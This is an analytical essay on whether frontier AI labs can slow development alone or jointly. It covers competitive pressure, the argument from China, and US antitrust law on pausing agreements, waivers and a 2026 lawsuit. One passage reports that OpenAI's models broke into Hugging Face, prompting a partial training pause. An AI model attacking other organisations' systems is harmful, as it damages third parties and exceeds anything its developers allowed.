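The 2023 letter was clearer than the later proposals about when to stop and for how long. The best new idea since then is to put evaluators inside the labs, where they could see a training run that a lab had hidden from its rivals. But evaluators can confirm that a lab is keeping to a limit only after someone has set one. Amodei's November proposal for legislation is meant to solve this by setting legal speed limits. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's offer in June to pause temporarily if others did.

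### Whether a lab can slow down alone

*Pacing the Frontier* describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Axios took this to mean that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Favaro and Clark were more careful, writing that one lab could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than several labs together. Events later in 2026 suggest they were right, at least about short delays.

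After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described as a pause in parts of its frontier-model development. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, with major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, so the pause can't have set it back much against its rivals. However, OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose models attack other businesses can lose customers and face lawsuits, so fixing the problem may be in its interest whatever its rivals do. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of whether a lab would slow down mainly for everyone else's benefit.

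Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

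In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled how long the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Their median estimate was 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay.

A six-week pause by one lab can delay a dangerous capability by much less than six weeks. If Anthropic would have been the first to reach the capability, ten days ahead of the next lab, its pause delays the capability's arrival by only ten days, because the next lab still gets there on its original schedule. If another lab would have been first, the pause causes no delay. Even Anthropic's own progress slips by less than six weeks, because its smaller-scale research continues.

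The estimate supports the replacement argument for a short delay at one lab. It also shows how much more the labs could achieve together, since no rival would fill the gap if all of them stopped for six weeks. Anthropic's delay might still help bring about a joint pause. Anthropic gives something up by delaying, so the delay should do more than a public statement to persuade rivals that the company would keep its side of a deal. If rivals think D is about 10, even a small increase in trust could change their decision.

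### The argument from China

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has said that the United States cannot pause because China will not. This is the replacement argument applied to countries instead of companies. Axios reported in July that US labs and policymakers feared losing their lead in AI to China, whose freely downloadable models were closing the gap. Amodei shares part of this fear.

Racing is the better reply to a country that is certain to race, in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. So Bessent may be right that the United States shouldn't pause alone. But *Pacing the Frontier* asks for an international effort, and opposing that requires the stronger claim that China would refuse or break a deal under which both countries slowed. China's unwillingness to stop first doesn't show this. If officials in Beijing reason about Washington as Bessent reasons about Beijing,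 each government will take the other's racing as proof that it has to race too, even if both would prefer to slow together.

Governments have escaped this position before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side's inspectors visit the other's sites. Favaro and Clark cite it as evidence that verification is possible, but they add that such arrangements took decades to build and that there won't be that much time with AI. But the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

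Governments are in some respects better placed than labs to make a deal. A government can inspect the companies on its territory and punish those that break a limit, whereas a lab can do neither to its rivals. According to one suggestion in thezvi's post, a deal could also start with just the United States and China, since many other countries would follow them. However, no court can force either country to comply, and inspections might expose military or commercial secrets.

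The United States could also slow down somewhat without any deal. As long as its labs are ahead, they can all delay their work by less than their lead without being overtaken. Amodei believes coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead, and he wants to keep US export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. The controls may give US labs more time, but could also make China less willing to negotiate.

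The Trump administration has argued that international governance of AI would put the United States at a disadvantage against China, but The Next Web wrote in July that this position might be softening. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but Bessent's argument would be stronger if China had refused even a hotline.

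## What antitrust law allows competing labs to agree

American labs that want to slow down together also face antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree to. Much of that law serves to keep companies in a prisoner's dilemma. If two companies agree on a high price, each can gain by secretly undercutting the other, although both earn more if neither does. The law punishes such agreements, which keeps companies competing and lowers the prices their customers pay. A joint pause in AI development has the same form as a cartel, but its supporters say it would protect people outside the industry instead of exploiting them.

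### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, that could cover almost any business contract, so courts apply two tests. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so the companies can't defend themselves by showing that the agreement did some good.

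Agreements to limit output usually fall under the per se rule too. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The antitrust researcher Felstead argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court could see a joint pause as such an agreement, since the labs would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

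In that case, however, the Court judged the NCAA's limits on televised college football under the rule of reason rather than the per se rule, because a sports league can't exist without some agreements between its members. The NCAA still lost. Labs would find it harder to make the same argument, since each can build its models without the others.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In its view, Congress had already decided that competition produces better results. The labs' argument that competition makes them careless closely resembles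 the engineers'.

Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because its possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from a lab. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who had no part in hiring the engineer, so the difference is mostly one of scale. A lab's lawyers can't count on a court being persuaded by that difference, though it might be.

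### Four ways to arrange a pause

The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models when they hear of the failure. The developer then finds out what went wrong and adds safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, this scheme would stop only work related to a specific danger.

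Besides pausing training, the labs would hold back the release of similar models, stop publishing related research and restrict access to similar models already on the market. Customers would notice the restricted access at once, and a court would easily recognise it as a cut in output.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The last column below largely follows Felstead's analysis.

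| Version | Who makes a lab pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, though the public can press it to | Low, because the labs have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The other labs, through contractual penalties | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each lab | Lower than for a direct agreement, but real |
| Legal requirement | A regulator that can impose fines | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

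In the voluntary version, labs publish their test results before releasing a model, and outsiders can then press them to pause. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions, because nobody could make sure labs complied, and a single lab that carried on might cause severe harm.

A pausing agreement would be a contract between the labs, with an independent arbitrator to settle disputes. Alaga and Schuett doubt that labs would sign one, and point out that a lab could break it and pay the fine. They suggest penalties tied to revenue, large enough to make this too expensive. But courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so if the agreement violated antitrust law, a lab could break it without paying the penalty, and the remaining labs would face the same prisoner's dilemma as before.

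With a shared auditor, each lab signs a separate agreement authorising the auditor to test its models, tell other labs about a failure and decide when work can resume. Alaga and Schuett favour this version as a good balance between what would help and what labs might accept. They also suspect that separate agreements with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, although they stress that they aren't antitrust experts. Felstead is less confident, because one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market.

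Courts can treat separate contracts with the same intermediary as a single agreement if each company signs on the understanding that its rivals will too. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld such a finding against the retailer Toys "R" Us, whose suppliers had each agreed to restrict sales to discount warehouses as long as their competitors did the same. Alaga and Schuett expect labs to accept a powerful auditor only if their main competitors also take part. A court could treat that condition as evidence of a conspiracy, even though it is sensible in a stag hunt.

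In another variation, pausing could be a condition of membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Alaga and Schuett thought this condition would comply with antitrust law, but the Supreme Court struck down the engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which was also an association's rule for its members.

Felstead's most important point is that the more effective a pause is, the easier it is to attack in court. A pause needs commitments, notices to other labs, verification and consequences for a lab that cheats in order to work. These features would help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement and what its terms were.

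If its rivals cheat, a lab can penalize them without a contract by speeding up again, as in the repeated game. Antitrust law does not prohibit a company from going back to competing.

### What labs can do without agreeing to slow down

A lab can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run in November 2026. Several labs can slow down at the same time if each makes its own decision. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territory, because the complaint alleged little more than that each had stayed out. A plaintiff needs more than parallel behaviour, and courts look for, among other things, conduct that would have been against a company's interest if it had acted alone.

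Whether labs face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt could matter in court if several of them slowed down together. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, slowing is never in a lab's interest, so a secret deal would be a natural explanation. Labs make that explanation more plausible when they insist that none of them can slow down alone. In a stag hunt, a lab that sees its rivals slowing has its own reason to follow, even without a promise from them.

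Public offers are harder to classify. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if other leading labs verifiably did the same bound nobody when Anthropic made it. But if a rival had publicly accepted and both had slowed down, a court might have treated the exchange as an agreement. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with another project and start assisting it raises a similar problem. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, but that the other project would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's assistance. Carrying out the promise could then mean making an illegal agreement to limit output.

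Labs have much more freedom to cooperate on safety when they don't agree to slow development. Joint tests, accident reports and common safety standards needn't restrict what anyone sells, and courts would normally judge them under the rule of reason. The White House accord of September 2026 is fairly safe legally because it sets no limit on the pace of development. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation of publicly released models. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators, but they could also have been protecting trade secrets, so the omission is only weak evidence that antitrust law was the obstacle.

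Still, lawyers may advise against cooperation that a court would eventually allow. A lab could spend years defending itself, and if it lost, it might have to pay treble damages, or three times what its customers lost. A one in three chance of losing the case would make the expected damages equal to the customers' full loss. State attorneys general can also sue even if federal officials decide not to.

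Legal risk affects the labs' choices less the more dangerous they think racing is. Suppose each lab faces an expected legal cost, L, if both slow together, and none if either races. In the game with a shared disaster, slowing together is worth 3 − L to each lab, while racing against a lab that slows is worth 4 − D, so slowing is the better reply to a lab that slows only if L is less than D − 1. If D = 2, a legal cost above 1 turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but if D = 10, the cost would have to exceed 9. Antitrust law can therefore stop labs from slowing together if they think the danger is moderate, but it is a less convincing excuse for a lab that thinks racing is likely to be ruinous.

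### The request for a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the government to help labs talk to each other about slowing down. He wrote that the government wouldn't need to take part, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin building confidence in its safety work. They may both be right, since labs can bring in outside evaluators or share test methods without a waiver, but agreeing to limit the pace of development would be much riskier legally.

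Officials were hostile to the idea of an exemption. Three days after Amodei's essay, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that regulation would protect the leading companies from new competitors, and that the exemption would make this worse. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. By October, the administration was accusing the companies of trying to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

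Other critics agreed, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The worry about a cartel is reasonable, because a pause could let labs spend less on training while still selling their existing models. Alaga and Schuett also warn that a leading lab could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors. If several auditors worked with different labs, a lab that had fallen behind might do the same to catch up.

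But an exemption alone wouldn't keep newcomers out. A lab that refused to join could carry on and overtake the others. Ferguson's objection is stronger when an exemption comes with regulation, since new rules can be harder for a small company to meet. Amodei wants both, so Congress would need to consider their combined effect.

### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 18 September, four customers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their claim that the companies largely coordinated on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. The customers argue that an agreement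 to develop AI more slowly than competition would require reduces the value of their subscriptions.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's remark about not waiting for one. The plaintiffs can present Altman's remark as a decision to go ahead without permission. They also allege that the coordination began months earlier, as *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports. If they prove that, the replies on 12 September will look less like spontaneous support for an essay.

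The case seems weak on the public statements alone. None of the four executives announced a shared speed limit, a starting date or a penalty. To win damages, the plaintiffs would also have to show a loss, which is difficult if the labs carried on at the same pace. Sceptics conclude from the statements that the labs promised very little, and the same point could help the labs in court.

The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, acknowledged the danger, saying AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The four companies didn't immediately respond to an Associated Press request for comment the next day. The case appears to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling by early December.

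### Changing the rules

The government could reduce the uncertainty without changing the law by issuing new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC had such guidelines until December 2024, with "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew them as outdated, over Ferguson's dissent, and in February 2026 asked for public comments on whether to write new ones. A former FTC general counsel welcomed the inquiry as timely in a comment for the Mercatus Center. Felstead wants new guidelines to specify when a pause would fall under the rule of reason.

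A lab with a specific plan could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department explains how it would treat the proposal. This would take more work, but the labs would have to settle the details that Anthropic's June offer left open. Neither guidelines nor a letter would stop customers or state officials from suing, though a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

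Most of the antitrust experts on a November panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be useful. The Chamber, a business lobby, didn't name the experts. One said that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another warned that if officials could weigh safety against competition, they might have to weigh many other social goals too, and that the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision might not allow them to weigh safety at all. But one thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance.

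Congress could go further. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. It could protect joint safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary limits tied to a specific danger, with a transparent process for reviewing them. Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI could let one lab warn another about a dangerous capability, but wouldn't by itself let them agree to stop work. Earlier in 2026, senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense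 bill*).

The clearest solution is a law that requires every lab to stop or slow under the same conditions. Felstead considers this the least likely solution in the near term, but Amodei's November proposal for legal speed limits is an attempt at such a law. It would remove most of the antitrust problem, because the labs would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other. It would also bind labs that doubt the danger, whereas an antitrust exemption only lets willing labs make a deal.
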